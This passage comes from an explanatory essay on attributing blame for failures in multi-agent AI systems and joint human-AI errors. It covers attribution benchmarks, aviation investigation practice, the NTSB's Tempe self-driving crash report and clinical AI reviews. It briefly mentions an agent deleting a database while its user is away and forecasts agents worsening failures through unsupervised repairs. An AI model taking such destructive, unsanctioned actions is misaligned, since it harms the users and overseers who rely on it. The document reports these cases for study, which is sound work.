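| Claude Opus 4.8 | 62% | 46% | 79% | 39% |
| GPT-5.6 Terra | 65% | 52% | 68% | 36% |
| Gemma 4B (a small open model) | 27% | 8% | 61% | 7% |

The test was small. *Can Failed Trajectories Reveal Where Agents Go Wrong?* (2026) counts 126 short traces and 58 long ones in the full collection, but the researchers apparently used only 63 of the short traces and 28 of the long ones, because all the scores are multiples of 1/63 and 1/28 respectively. Opus 5's 36% on long traces is therefore 10 out of 28, and its true accuracy on such traces could plausibly be from 21% to 54%. Opus 4.8 got only one more long trace right than Opus 5 did.

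In 13 of the 28 long traces, Opus 5 named the right agent but the wrong step. Gemma 4B shows an even larger gap between its accuracy on agents and on steps, which suggests that a judge can often name the right agent just by picking one that frequently fails. In a joint error, a judge might likewise correctly blame the AI but identify the wrong lapse, and the hospital would then fix the wrong thing.

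Many wrong answers are close to the right step. In *DeFA*, Deng, Zheng and colleagues (2026) gave the language model GLM-5.2 whole traces from Who&When. It named the exact step in 17.9% of cases, but came within one step in 46.7% and within three steps in 68.5%. A near miss may be good enough for a developer looking for a bug, but it is much less useful when a person and an AI take turns, because the neighbouring step usually belongs to the other party.

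Deng and colleagues got better results by having the judge first map which steps used information from which earlier ones. In one run, an agent retrieved a table of film rankings, a second agent overlooked a film when comparing two rankings, and a later step gave the wrong total. The map helped the judge trace the mistake to the comparison, since the retrieved table included the missing film. With this method, GLM-5.2 found the exact step where the error occurred in 52.7% of cases.

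The judging models may also contain more information than they give in their answers. Zheng and colleagues trained probes on the activations of seven small open models as they read the traces. These probes examine the judge, while the interpretability tools described earlier examine the system that failed. For the largest model, Qwen 7B, the best prompting method found the right step in 14% of short traces and 7% of long ones, while the probes found it in 48% and 29%. Zheng and colleagues call this a "knows-but-won't-say" gap.

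They then tried to close the gap by changing the models' internal workings. Some *attention heads*, the parts of a model that select which earlier text to use, concentrated on the failing step, while others had more influence on the written answer. Feeding the step chosen by the first set of heads into the second set raised Qwen 7B's accuracy on short traces to 30%.

Part of the gap may come from training, because the researchers trained the probes on labelled failures and gave the prompted models no such training. A probe could have learned what failing steps in this collection usually look like. The researchers also did not probe the large commercial models, and Opus 5 found the right step in 51% of short traces when prompted. An investigator with access to a strong judge therefore has little reason yet to probe a small model.

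### Planted errors

*Who&When Pro* (2026) avoids relying on experts by planting the errors. It replays a successful run exactly up to a chosen step, introduces an error there and lets the system continue. This produced 12,326 failed runs, some involving images or video.

When researchers plant an error in a run that was on course to succeed, they know what they changed and have good reason to think that it caused the failure. This comes close to a but-for test and doesn't depend on anyone's opinion. It also takes much less work than having experts read thousands of traces. The cause is still slightly uncertain, because the agents make new random choices after the planted error and might sometimes have failed anyway.

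Judges do much better on planted errors. Across the methods and models that Deng and colleagues compared, accuracy in identifying the exact step ranged from 15% to 53% on Who&When, but from 64% to 80% on 300 text runs with planted errors from *Who&When Pro*. *CoEvo-RSI* (2026) leaves out the single-agent runs on the grounds that attribution there is "nearly saturated".

Xu and Gao (2026), in *Auditing Failure Attribution*, found that some of these errors are easy to find without recognising why they are wrong. One planted error occurs in a text game, where an agent declares that a book is ready to be placed although an earlier step recorded that the book wasn't there. To recognise the mistake, a judge has to compare the two steps. Xu and Gao trained a simple program that reads each step separately, so it can't make that comparison. It still found the planted error in all 311 runs of this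 agent and in 95% of 3,276 runs of another.

The program was apparently responding to how the agent wrote when instructed to make a mistake. It gave the most weight to common words such as "already", "so" and "now". The game-playing agent's traces also revealed the error in a second way, because the written reasoning stopped after the planted error in 310 of the 311 runs. Anyone could find almost every error by choosing the last step that had any reasoning, without reading it.

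GPT-4.1, Claude Sonnet 5 and o3 mostly didn't use this shortcut. They found 56% to 59% of the errors, and GPT-4.1 and Sonnet 5 lost at most 9 percentage points when the researchers filled in plausible reasoning after the error. But small models that Xu and Gao had trained on the correct answers scored at least 99.7% on the original runs and lost 31 to 99 points after the same change. A hospital choosing an attribution tool should therefore be suspicious of a near-perfect score on planted errors, especially if the developer trained the tool on errors planted in the same way.

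Another collection, AFTraj, contains both planted and natural errors, and Xu and Gao show that the mixture can decide which method looks better:

| Method | Accuracy on 108 planted errors | Accuracy on 55 natural errors | Accuracy on all 163 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Program that reads the words of one step at a time | 66% | 20% | 50% |
| GPT-4.1 | 48% | 55% | 50% |

The two methods tie only because about two thirds of the errors are planted. Task type may explain part of the difference, since all the coding failures were planted and most of the natural failures came from general agent tasks. On those agent tasks alone, the program's advantage on planted errors was 12.5 points instead of 46, and could have been due to chance.

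### What the judge gets to read

Some of the low scores on Who&When may be due to missing evidence. Its traces record what each agent wrote, but not the full instructions and messages the agent received. In *Seeing the Whole Elephant*, Chen, Wang and colleagues (2026) estimate that a developer couldn't reliably identify the cause of at least 21% of the Who&When failures from this record. They built TraceElephant, a set of 220 failures with the complete inputs and a working copy of each system. When the judge could search the full trace, it named the right agent in 66% of cases and the right step in 30%, compared with 54% and 17% when it saw only the outputs.

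Replay helped less, since letting the judge rerun the system from suspicious steps raised its accuracy in identifying the decisive step only from 30% to 33%. But the judge used replay only to check steps it had already picked out from the trace, so this is a weak test of what an investigator could learn from running hundreds of altered versions.

Early errors were particularly hard to find in one of the three systems, Magentic-One, where a central agent directs several specialists. The judge found the decisive step in 52% of cases when it fell in the last third of the run, but in only 8% when it fell in the first third. An early planning mistake often looks reasonable until something else goes wrong. When an AI advises and a person decides, the person acts last, so a judge with the same weakness may notice the person's mistake more readily than the AI's earlier one.

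### When the experts disagree

TraceElephant's experts labelled the failures independently before discussing the difficult cases. Their agreement, measured by *Krippendorff's alpha* (1 is perfect agreement, 0 is chance level), was 0.72 on the responsible agent and 0.64 on the step. These figures are respectable, but the final labels no longer show where the experts had disagreed.

The experts also followed a rule that when one agent makes a mistake and another has the job of catching it, the decisive step is the moment the checker fails to do so. In the missed-cancer case, that step would be the radiologist's reading, because the mistake was still recoverable and checking the scan was the radiologist's job. Under Who&When's definition, the decisive step would be the AI's wrong mark, because it came first, provided that a correct mark would have led this radiologist to catch the cancer. The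 two rules therefore attribute the same event to different contributors, even if everyone agrees on the facts. A judge trained on TraceElephant's labels might routinely hold human reviewers responsible for an AI's mistakes because of the experts' rule.

*Rethinking Failure Attribution in Multi-Agent Systems* (In, Kim and colleagues, 2026) gave experts more freedom. Three people with between five and more than ten years' experience in AI each marked every step they thought had helped cause the failure in 289 traces, which form a collection called MP-Bench. Of the steps that at least one expert marked, all three marked 16.2%, two marked 27.8%, and only one marked 56.1%. These figures imply that when one expert had marked a step, the chance that a particular colleague had marked it too was about 48%.

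These figures somewhat overstate the disagreement about what mainly went wrong. The experts could mark as many steps as they liked, so a strict expert and a lenient one could agree on the worst mistake and still differ on several minor ones. But some of the disagreement was about what the agents should have done. For example, In and colleagues describe one analyst who thinks the agents should have searched the web first and another who considers it acceptable to start by writing code. The analysts are judging the same conduct by different standards, so more evidence about what happened wouldn't settle the matter.

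In et al. conclude that tests with a single right answer make judges look worse than they are. If two of three experts blame step 4 but the official answer is step 7, a judge that picks step 4 scores zero. The researchers instead ran each judge three times, ranked the steps by how often it picked them, and scored how closely this ranking matched the experts' ranking, with 1 being a perfect match. Claude Sonnet 4.5 scored 0.79 on short traces and 0.44 on long ones, while a random ranking scored 0.31 and 0.13.

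Single-answer tests are probably too harsh on natural failures. But a ranking can be far better than random and still be a poor basis for an individual finding, and 0.44 is some way from agreement with the experts. GPT-4.1 also missed about 41% of the errors planted in the text game. Disagreement among experts can't explain those misses, because no experts decided where the errors were. Judges therefore seem to have real limitations, in addition to any unfairness in the tests.

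Experts may agree more readily on whether a failure came from the AI or from the task it was given. In *Verifying the Verifiers*, annotators classified failures in software tasks as reflecting either the agent's limitations or a defect in the task, such as an ambiguous specification or a broken environment. Their agreement was 0.929 on another scale where 1 is perfect. Investigators may therefore get a more dependable answer when they ask whether to improve the AI or the set-up that people gave it than when they ask for the exact step. This result comes from software tasks, though, where investigators can run the code to check whether the task was broken.

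### Naming several candidates

A judge that is unsure could name several steps instead of one. Feng, Sui and colleagues (2026), in *Conformal Agent Error Attribution*, developed a way to do this with a guaranteed success rate. It uses *conformal prediction*, a statistical method that turns a model's uncertain scores into a set of candidates. Suppose an investigator has 99 old failures with known decisive steps and wants a 90% guarantee:

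1. *Score stretches of the trace.* A model rates how likely any run of consecutive steps is to contain the decisive one.
2. *Find the threshold each old failure needed.* The program starts at the end of the trace and extends a stretch backwards until its score passes a threshold, then does the same forwards from the beginning. The overlap between the two stretches is the candidate set. For each old failure, the investigator records the lowest threshold at which the overlap includes the decisive step.
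3. *Choose a threshold for new failures.* The investigator arranges the 99 thresholds in order and takes the 90th lowest.

The set for a new failure then has at least a 90% probability of containing the decisive step, even if the scoring model is poor, though a poor model makes the sets longer. The candidate steps in a set are always consecutive, so a developer can return the system to the point just before them and let it try again.

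The guarantee holds only if the new failure is like a random draw from the same source as the old ones. A software update or a different kind of patient could break this condition. The guarantee is also an average over many failures, so the method could do well on simple cases and badly on complicated ones. It also assumes that each failure has one decisive step, although Feng and colleagues acknowledge that small errors may build up into a large one.

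For the missed cancer, the candidate set might include every step from the AI's mark to the radiologist's verdict. The hospital would learn that the decisive step is probably one of these, which reflects the uncertainty but doesn't help it choose between the AI and the radiologist.

### Testing cases with people in them

Most of these tests can't show whether a method handles joint causation. The survey *Beyond Individual Intelligence* (Qi, Ma and colleagues, 2026) describes the usual goal as identifying the responsible agent and the decisive step. When researchers plant only one error, a judge that always names one culprit is never penalized for doing so. That judge would be wrong about the missed cancer if the AI's mark and the radiologist's hurry were both but-for causes.

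Some tests plant several errors at once. *Aegis* (2025) corrupts the instructions or answers of one or more agents, and keeps the run if the whole team then fails. *POIROT* (2026) introduces a test that includes combined faults in AI systems for clinical rehabilitation and financial trading, and counts an answer as correct only if it names exactly the right set of agents. This strict scoring is important because partial credit can reward blaming everyone. Xu and Gao found that blaming every agent in *Aegis* scored 49.2% with partial credit, almost the same as GPT-4.1's 50.0%. When only exactly right sets counted, that strategy scored 1.5% and GPT-4.1 scored 20.7%.

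The official answer in *Aegis* is the list of errors the researchers planted, some of which may have made no difference. If they planted two errors, the answer is the same whether either one alone would have made the team fail or the failure needed both. Researchers could distinguish these cases by removing each planted error in turn and running the system again. Some failures may also have no decisive step. *Risks and Controls for Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) calls this "diffuse causation", where harm emerges from many individually reasonable actions and investigators can attribute it only to the whole group.

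A few recent studies do include the user among the possible causes. *Long-Horizon Agent Trajectory Attribution* (2026) contains 1,351 labelled runs in which an agent's action might come from the user's instruction, a tool's result, stored memory or a setting. This resembles the prescription case, where the wrong dose could have come from the doctor's typing or from a cancelled prescription in the record. But the only user contribution it considers is what the user wrote, and an investigator would also want to know whether the doctor should have caught the error in the draft.

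Studies of customer-service agents also treat the user's conduct as a possible source of failure, although the user is often another language model. In *τ-Emotion-Bench* (2026), a judge reads each failed conversation and attributes each error it finds to the agent or the simulated user. In *τ-Knowledge* (2026), two human annotators checked the simulated users and found errors serious enough to prevent success in only 4 of 194 conversations.

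Real people seem to behave differently from simulated users. In *CUEing User Simulators* (2026), a researcher and an automated analyser sorted failed conversations with both kinds of user by cause. They attributed 21% of the failures to the user when the users were people, and between 35% and 94% for several kinds of simulated user. A method that works well on simulated users' mistakes might therefore do badly on real people's. Although the study included real people, the causes it assigned are themselves attributions, and it has no independent answers to check them against.

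Other researchers remove such cases before testing. *Tracing Agentic Failure from the Flow of Success* (2026) collected 100 failed runs and discarded the 12 that the agent's behaviour had not caused. This is sensible for finding an agent's faulty step, but the test then never penalises a method for blaming an agent that wasn't responsible. An AI vendor would care a great deal about that mistake.

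Researchers could build a better test from experiments that record people's answers before showing them the AI's advice, such as the quiz tournaments described earlier. They could hide a team's first answer, use an attribution method to judge whether the advice caused the team's final mistake, and then check that judgment against the first answer. This would work best for teams that were right before they saw the advice.

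### Right totals from wrong findings

An organisation can learn how many errors its AI causes from a method that is often wrong about individual cases. Suppose that 100 incidents each have a single cause, and that the AI truly caused 40 of them. An attribution method catches 80% of these, but also wrongly names the AI in 30% of the other 60:

| | Method names the AI | Method doesn't name the AI | Total |
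|---|---|---|---|
| AI caused it | 32 | 8 | 40 |
| Something else caused it | 18 | 42 | 60 |
| Total | 50 | 50 | 100 |

The method names the AI 50 times, which is 10 too many. But if earlier tests have established its error rates, the organisation can correct the total:

true share = (share named − false-blame rate) / (catch rate − false-blame rate)

Here that is (0.50 − 0.30) / (0.80 − 0.30) = 0.40, or 40 incidents, which is exactly right.

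Even after the total is corrected, 18 of the 50 findings against the AI are still wrong, and the calculation doesn't show which ones. A vendor that had to pay compensation in all 50 cases would pay for 18 errors its product didn't cause, while 8 other patients whom the AI did harm would get nothing from the vendor.

The proportion of wrong findings also depends on how often the AI is actually responsible. At another hospital, where the AI caused only 10 of 100 incidents, the same method would attribute 35 incidents to the AI, 27 of them wrongly. The formula would still recover the correct total of 10. So a method's accuracy in a test is not enough to determine how reliable an individual finding is elsewhere.

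Chance also affects the total. With these error rates and 100 incidents, the method would usually name the AI between 41 and 59 times, so the corrected total could easily be anywhere from 23 to 57. With 1,000 incidents, the corrected share would usually fall between 35% and 45%.

Adding more incidents doesn't correct for wrong error rates. If the method's real false-blame rate is 40% instead of 30%, then 50 findings against the AI imply that it caused only 25 incidents, not 40. An organisation could easily make this mistake by measuring the rates on planted errors, because some methods perform very differently on natural ones. For joint errors, it would need rates from incidents that involved real people and where somebody had established the cause in another way.

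Requiring two methods to agree would make each finding more reliable. If both had the error rates above and their mistakes were unrelated, they would agree in blaming the AI about 31 times, and only about 5 of those findings would be wrong. But they would catch fewer of the AI's errors, about 26 of the 40 instead of 32. Two language models may also well make the same mistakes, particularly if they are copies of one model. In and colleagues found that repeated runs of a single model disagreed with each other much less than different models did, so a second run of the same model adds less evidence than it seems to.

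## Investigating to prevent a repeat

A hospital that wants to prevent another missed cancer needs to know which changes would make a repeat less likely, and it can make several of them at once. It can do this without working out what share of the last miss was due to the AI. Aviation investigators have long worked this way, because many air accidents involve pilots, automation, airlines and manufacturers together.

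### Keeping investigation separate from blame

The International Civil Aviation Organization (ICAO), a UN agency, maintains the international rules for investigating aircraft accidents and incidents in Annex 13 to the Convention on International Civil Aviation. According to ICAO's *Manual of Aircraft Accident and Incident Investigation* (2015), the sole objective of an investigation is to prevent accidents and incidents, and any proceedings to apportion blame or liability must be separate. This separation makes it easier for people to talk. A pilot who thinks investigators are gathering evidence for a prosecutor has good reason to keep quiet, and so does a radiologist who expects a disciplinary hearing.

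*ICAO Annex 13 at a Glance* (2026), a summary by the international associations of airlines (IATA) and pilots (IFALPA), divides a final report into facts, analysis, conclusions and safety recommendations. The conclusions list *findings*, the points that investigators think the evidence supports. Some findings rule out a possibility, such as a mechanical fault. The conclusions also list causes, contributing factors or both. A *cause* is an action, omission, event or condition that led to the accident. A *contributing factor* is one whose absence would have made the accident less likely or less severe.

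The test for a contributing factor is easier to meet than the but-for test because the investigator doesn't have to establish that correcting the factor would have saved the patient. In the invented case, either a correct mark or a careful reading would have made a miss less likely, so the wrong mark and the hurry both qualify. The definition also covers combinations of factors, so it still applies if the tumour was so faint that a correct mark and a careful reading would have helped only together.

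IFALPA, the pilots' federation, would like accident reports to stop using the word "causes". Its *Removal of “Causes” in Final Reports of Annex 13 Investigations* (2023) argues that journalists often read only the paragraph under that heading, which makes a complicated accident look like a few easily avoided mistakes. Australia, Brazil and several other countries already avoid the word. ICAO's *Report on Agenda Item 1.4* (2008) records the opposing view, that explaining why an accident happened is the investigators' fundamental job, and that less expert or less impartial organisations may do it if they don't. The ICAO meeting compromised by letting each country use "causes", "contributing factors" or both.

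### The death in Tempe

The US National Transportation Safety Board investigates road crashes on the same principle. It doesn't assign fault, and federal law bars anyone from using its accident reports in a civil suit for damages. Its *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019) concerns a Volvo that Uber had converted into a self-driving test car. On the night of March 18, 2018, the car killed a woman who was pushing a bicycle across a road in Tempe, Arizona. An operator sat in the driver's seat to take over if necessary.

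The software detected the woman 5.6 seconds before impact. It classified her variously as a vehicle, a bicycle and an unknown object, but never as a pedestrian, because Uber had not designed it to account for people crossing away from a crosswalk. Whenever the classification changed, it discarded her earlier movements, so it failed to predict that she would walk into the car's path. It detected the emergency 1.2 seconds before impact. To guard against false alarms, Uber had programmed it to delay braking for a second in such cases, without alerting the operator. After that second, avoiding her would have required harder braking than Uber allowed, and the software was designed not to brake hard merely to soften an impact. The alert sounded 0.2 seconds before impact.

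The operator was streaming a television show on her phone. She looked down towards it for 34% of the time the car was moving, and looked up only about a second before the collision. She told investigators that she had been using the car's tablet, but its data showed otherwise. The NTSB estimated that an attentive operator would have had two to four seconds to notice the pedestrian and start responding in time to prevent the crash.

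Uber had also removed or neglected several protections. Five months earlier, it had stopped sending a second person in each car. Supervisors rarely reviewed the videos from the cameras pointed at operators. Uber also switched off Volvo's own collision warning and emergency braking whenever its software was driving, because the two systems' radars could interfere with each other. Volvo simulated 20 variations of the pedestrian's movements, and its braking system avoided her in 17 and cut the impact speed to under 10 mph in the other three. Volvo had an interest in the result and assumed ideal sensors, but in a separate track test by Thatcham Research, a British organisation, the standard car also avoided a dummy or slowed down significantly.

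The NTSB made six recommendations, and none was addressed to the operator:

| Factor | What the NTSB found | What followed |
|---|---|---|
| Software | It could not predict the pedestrian's path and withheld emergency braking | No separate recommendation, since Uber had already changed both features |
| Volvo's safety systems | Switching them off removed a layer of protection | No separate recommendation, since Uber had already restored them |
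| Operator | Her distraction was a typical effect of trusting reliable automation too much | No separate recommendation, since Uber had brought back the second operator and begun monitoring attention in real time |
| Uber's management | It had no safety plan and poor oversight of operators | Uber should finish setting up a safety management system |
| Arizona | It had no safety-focused approval process for tests | The state should require applications with plans for inattentive operators, and have experts review them |
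| Federal regulator | Safety self-assessments were voluntary | The regulator should make them mandatory and evaluate them |

The two rows about regulators cover four of the recommendations. The sixth asked an association of state vehicle agencies to encourage other states to do the same as Arizona. At the crossing itself, the city of Tempe had also replaced a decorative brick path on the central reservation, which looked like a walkway, with rocks.

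The NTSB named the operator's failure to monitor the road as the probable cause, and listed Uber's management failures, the pedestrian's crossing and Arizona's weak oversight as contributing factors. A causal reason for this ranking is hard to find. An attentive operator would probably have prevented the death, but so would Volvo's automatic braking, and the evidence for each is about as good. The ranking had no visible effect on the recommendations. A company that read only the probable cause might have replaced the operator and changed nothing else. The next operator would probably have become distracted too, since the investigators concluded that people are very poor at watching for rare failures in automation.

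Some of the press coverage supports the pilots' worry about the word "cause". Bus & Motorcoach News' *Plenty of blame for pedestrian fatality involving experimental autonomous vehicle* said that the pedestrian, the car's owner, the operator and the regulators were all listed as "probable causes", which is true only of the operator. Its headline also misrepresented the report, which assigned no blame. But most of the blame in the article came from the contributing factors, so dropping the word "cause" would probably not have helped much.

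### How the method affects the findings

Dekker (2017) distinguishes two views of human error. In the old view, it is the conclusion of an investigation, and in the new view it is the starting point, because people's mistakes are connected to their tools, tasks and working conditions. *What do applications of system thinking analysis methods tell us* (2019) identifies four leading systems approaches. Two of these are widely used methods that look beyond the person who made the last mistake, but in different ways.

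The Human Factors Analysis and Classification System (HFACS), by the psychologists Scott Shappell and Douglas Wiegmann, sorts what went wrong into categories on four levels. For the missed cancer, an investigator might fill them in like this:

| HFACS level | Possible entry |
|---|---|
| Unsafe acts (errors and rule violations) | The radiologist looked too briefly to see the tumour |
| Preconditions for unsafe acts | Time pressure, and a misleading mark on the screen |
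| Unsafe supervision | The department assigned too many scans |
| Organisational influences | The hospital never tested how the software affected its readers |

The AI's mistake is treated here only as one of the conditions surrounding the radiologist's mistake. That made sense when the automation was a cockpit instrument, but it fits badly when an agent deletes a database while its user is away.

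Causal Analysis based on System Theory (CAST), by the engineer Nancy Leveson, treats an accident as a failure to keep a hazard under control. It has five steps:

1. *Collect the basic facts.* The investigators define the loss and the hazard, describe the events without judging anyone, and list the questions that the events raise.
2. *Map the safety controls.* They draw a diagram of everyone and everything that was supposed to control the hazard, with the instructions and feedback that pass between them. For the cancer, it would include the radiologist, the AI, the department, the hospital's management, the vendor and the regulator.
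3. *Examine each part.* They ask what each one did to contribute to the loss and why it seemed reasonable at the time. For software, the question becomes why its designers built it that way.
4. *Examine the whole.* They look for problems that no single part explains, such as poor communication, or protections that weakened gradually.
5. *Plan improvements.* They recommend changes, decide who will make them and arrange to check whether they work.

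CAST suits joint errors better than HFACS because it gives the AI its own place in the diagram. It may also reveal missing connections. For example, if nobody told the vendor when radiologists overrode the software's marks, the vendor had no way to learn that the marks were often wrong. HFACS is better for counting. A hospital with 200 classified incidents can quickly see how many involved time pressure, while 200 CAST reports would take far longer to write and be difficult to compare.

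Investigators using the same set of categories don't always classify an accident the same way. Wiegmann and Shappell reported good agreement between people classifying airline accidents with HFACS, about 0.7 on a scale where 1 is perfect and 0 is chance level. Olsen and Shorrock (2010) found much poorer agreement among Australian military air traffic controllers who used a local version, particularly on the most detailed categories. Agreement is harder to measure for CAST because it produces an explanation instead of a set of labels. Even high agreement would not be enough, since two investigators could agree that the radiologist made an error and both overlook a fault in the viewing software that neither had looked for.

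Lundberg, Rollenhagen and Hollnagel (2009), in *What-You-Look-For-Is-What-You-Find*, examined eight accident investigation manuals. Each contained assumptions about how accidents happen and which factors matter, and all eight relied on what they call complex linear models, in which causes combine along a path to the accident. They argue that the causes investigators find reflect these assumptions. The evidence is indirect, because they studied the manuals and did not give the same accident to teams using different ones. But the principle is plausible, and accidents may do little to correct a bad model because, as Reiman and Rollenhagen point out, people can reinterpret even a major accident in hindsight to fit what they already believed.

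After a joint error, a hospital's patient-safety team may look only for human factors while the vendor's engineers look only for software bugs. Each team could then produce a competent report about half of the event. The hospital can reduce this risk by agreeing with the vendor, before anyone has a theory of the cause, that the investigation will cover the AI, the display, the workload and the radiologist.

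### Reviewing clinical AI failures

Surgeons have long held morbidity and mortality conferences, where they discuss deaths and complications to learn from them. In *AI Morbidity and Mortality*, Mui, Sittig and colleagues (2026) propose similar reviews for AI, based on what they call *tool-in-loop attribution*. Reviewers trace where risk entered or spread on the path from the patient's information to the hospital's response, which includes the AI's input and output, the display, the clinician's interpretation and the action taken. They then record the trigger that exposed the weakness, the mechanism that produced the risk, the effect on care and the corrective action.

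In one of their examples, an arthritis patient asks for a refill of methotrexate, and her pill bottle is labeled for daily use. Arthritis patients normally take this drug weekly, and a daily dose can kill. Claude Opus 4.7 recommended the daily dose. The trigger was incomplete medical records plus the wrong instruction on the bottle, and the mechanism was deferring to a mistaken source. The proposed actions include an automatic check of dosing frequency and a pharmacist's review of risky refills. Nobody has to decide how much the bottle, the AI or the doctor contributed to the error before adding these checks.

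Two reviewers classified five such cases on all four points and agreed on all 20 classifications. Their agreement is weak evidence that the method is reliable. The reviewers' initials match those of two of the paper's authors, who would probably apply their own categories consistently. The cases were also written examples in which no clinician accepted or rejected the AI's advice, so the reviewers never had to separate an AI's mistake from a person's. Mui and colleagues acknowledge that the framework still needs testing in practice.

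One of their rules would be useful for any joint error. If the logs or the model version are missing, the reviewers continue with what they have, but record the gap as a weakness that may also need fixing. This rule gives a hospital less to gain from keeping poor records.

### Replaying failures in customer service

An AI system that handles thousands of conversations a day gives investigators many more failures to learn from. Jiang, Lei and colleagues (2026), in *CARE*, describe how Keeta, a food-delivery business owned by the Chinese company Meituan, improves its customer-service agent. A separate AI model inspects the agent's conversations for failures, and each confirmed failure goes to whoever can repair its cause:

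| Cause | Response |
|---|---|
| The model made a bad decision despite valid tools | Train the model on a verified correction |
| The instructions were wrong, ambiguous or inconsistent | Rewrite them |
| A tool or the software around the model failed | Repair it |
| The inspection wrongly reported a failure | Recalibrate the inspector and discard the result |
| A timeout or missing file interrupted the process | Restore the service and draw no conclusion about quality |

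Where possible, the system replays the failed conversation and varies the model, the instructions and the tools one at a time. If it can't isolate the cause, it keeps a "multi-cause" or "unknown" label. Jiang and colleagues also warn against inferring a cause from timing, because an instruction that changed shortly before a failure may not have caused it.

Changing one component at a time can still miss the causes of a failure when more than one of them was sufficient. For example, wrong instructions and a tool's wrong delivery time might each have been enough to get a refund refused. Correcting only one would leave the refund refused, so the investigator has to correct both in the same replay. With three components, there are up to eight combinations to test, which is feasible for a short conversation.

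Over five rounds of training, the rate of confirmed failures in the inspection test fell from 6.42% to 1.97%, compared with 4.60% for the commercial model that Keeta wanted to replace. The experiments don't show how much of the improvement came from sorting the causes first, because they compared different ways of training on the corrections and did not compare training with and without the sorting.

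The list of causes also omits customer mistakes, which is understandable because Keeta can't retrain its customers, but it could make the agent's instructions clearer or have the agent ask for confirmation. A hospital that copied the scheme would need to add the radiologist's conduct and workload.

### Reporting serious incidents in the EU

EU law will require some companies to investigate AI failures. Article 73 of the AI Act requires providers of high-risk systems to report serious incidents to national authorities. These are incidents or malfunctions that directly or indirectly lead to a death, serious harm to someone's health, serious damage to property or the environment, serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure, or a breach of EU laws that protect fundamental rights.

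The provider must report as soon as it has established a causal link between the system and the incident, or a reasonable likelihood of one. The report is generally due within 15 days of the provider learning of the incident, but within 10 days if someone has died and two if the incident has disrupted critical infrastructure.

A provider therefore can't avoid reporting just because a person made the final decision. The European Commission's draft guidance from September 2025 gives the example of an AI system that misreads a medical image and leads a doctor to a wrong diagnosis. The threshold for reporting is also low enough that the provider doesn't have to finish attributing the error first, which is sensible, since nobody could reliably do that in 15 days. After reporting, the provider must investigate, and it must inform the authorities before altering the system in a way that could affect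 a later evaluation of the causes.

The missed cancer would mostly come under other rules, because Article 73 covers only breaches of fundamental rights for AI in medical devices. Manufacturers report patient harm under the EU's medical device regulation, which has a similar causal test. Article 73 concerns high-risk systems, so it will probably have little practical effect until the postponed rules for those systems start to apply.

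### Whether prevention needs a culprit

The hospital in the invented case could buy better software or give its radiologists more time. For scans like this one, correct marks from the software would prevent more misses than careful reading would. But if new software would take a year to arrive, the hospital should start by giving radiologists more time. Identifying the main cause matters less than working out what the hospital can change, how soon and at what cost.

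The hospital can also act on a finding that is probably wrong. Suppose there is a 30% chance that the viewing software entered "normal" because the AI had returned no result. If an engineer can remove that default in a day, the hospital should remove it without waiting for proof. It can both remove the default and retrain the AI, but it would be unfair to discipline two people because one of them was probably careless.

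So prevention requires at least one factor that somebody can change and that makes a difference when changed, but it doesn't require a single culprit. The hospital might conclude that the radiologist was careless and send them on a course. If the real problem was having 100 scans to read in an hour, the next radiologist will hurry too, and the probability of a miss when the AI is wrong will still be 0.60. Similarly, if the viewing software supplied the wrong mark, retraining the AI won't help, and everyone may wrongly believe the problem is solved. Jiang and colleagues worry about a subtler version of this mistake, in which training teaches the model to work around a broken tool that somebody should have repaired.

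Even a correct attribution can lead to a bad repair. When Jiang's team used preference optimisation, a common training method, on a small set of verified corrections, the agent learned to hand customers over to a human immediately and passed only 15.1% of its simulated cases. *What you find is not always what you fix* (Lundberg et al., 2010) examines how factors other than an accident's causes also influence which remedies investigators recommend. For example, a reminder to staff costs little and doesn't require renegotiating a software contract, so a hospital may choose it even when the software was the problem.

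### Whether investigations reduce repeats

Commercial flying has become much safer while Annex 13 has been in force, and airlines and manufacturers have repaired many specific defects because of investigators' reports. But aircraft, training and air traffic control also improved for other reasons, so the overall trend can't show how much the investigations contributed.

Comparing the number of errors before and after an investigation can be misleading too. Suppose a hospital misses an average of four cancers a year, then has a year with nine and investigates. The number will probably fall the next year even if the investigation achieves nothing, because nine was unusually high. A better test would have several hospitals adopt the same recommendation at different, randomly chosen times and compare those that have adopted it with those still waiting.

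The evidence is clearer that organisations often fail to learn. Engineering X's *Improving resilience to major safety events by analysing case studies* found similar warning signs across major accidents. After most of them, organisations applied the lessons only within the industry concerned, and they often addressed findings one by one without considering how changes might affect the rest of a complex system. According to the Energy Institute's *Reporting, investigating and learning from incidents, accidents and events* (2026), international regulators have expressed concern about organisations' ability to learn from incidents. Some lessons never reach the public. Centre for Aviation's *ICAO updates accident investigation framework to address conflicts of interest* cites an airline industry figure that only 48% of air accidents since 2018 had a published final report.

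In the Waymo school bus cases, cars kept passing buses after the software update. At least one of these passes followed a remote assistant's wrong answer, an error the update would not obviously have prevented. A regulator that counted only the number of buses passed might conclude that the original diagnosis was wrong, even though the update may have removed one cause and left another.

One advantage of AI is that investigators can test a repair on the recorded case before relying on it. The hospital can run the scan with the missed cancer through the updated program, along with hundreds of similar scans, and check that it now marks them correctly without raising many more false alarms. But this test doesn't show how radiologists will respond to the new version. If the updated program is right more often, they may check it less carefully and catch fewer of its remaining mistakes.

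Giving an AI more authority to make repairs could also give investigators more to explain. In *Wild AI-related reliability incidents are coming*, Hochstein (2026) expects companies to let agents respond first when their software fails, and expects this to work in many cases. Eventually, though, an agent may make a difficult problem worse, and people will step in only after several repairs have failed. This is a forecast, not based on any incident of exactly this kind. If it comes true, an investigator will have to separate the original fault from the agent's attempted repairs and from whatever people did in the confusion. Agents should therefore record what each action was meant to repair.

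### Accountability without blame

Critics argue that system-level findings let people and companies escape responsibility. The Tempe report partly supports this objection. An "inadequate safety culture" doesn't identify anyone responsible, and the formal findings attribute the decision to remove the second operator to a division of Uber without naming whoever made it. A company can accept such findings, announce reforms and leave the victim's family feeling that nobody has answered for the death. AI makes the problem worse, because "the system failed" can now refer to software, which nobody can punish.

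Supporters of what safety specialists call a *just culture* reply that protecting people who make honest mistakes doesn't mean excusing everything. EU Regulation 376/2014, which covers the reporting of aviation incidents, protects front-line staff from punishment for actions and decisions in keeping with their experience and training. The protection does not cover gross negligence, wilful violations or destructive acts. By this standard, a radiologist who hurried because of an impossible workload would be protected. The Tempe operator probably would not, since company rules prohibited using a phone in the moving car. She might still argue that Uber rarely enforced the rule and had given her a job that people are known to do badly.

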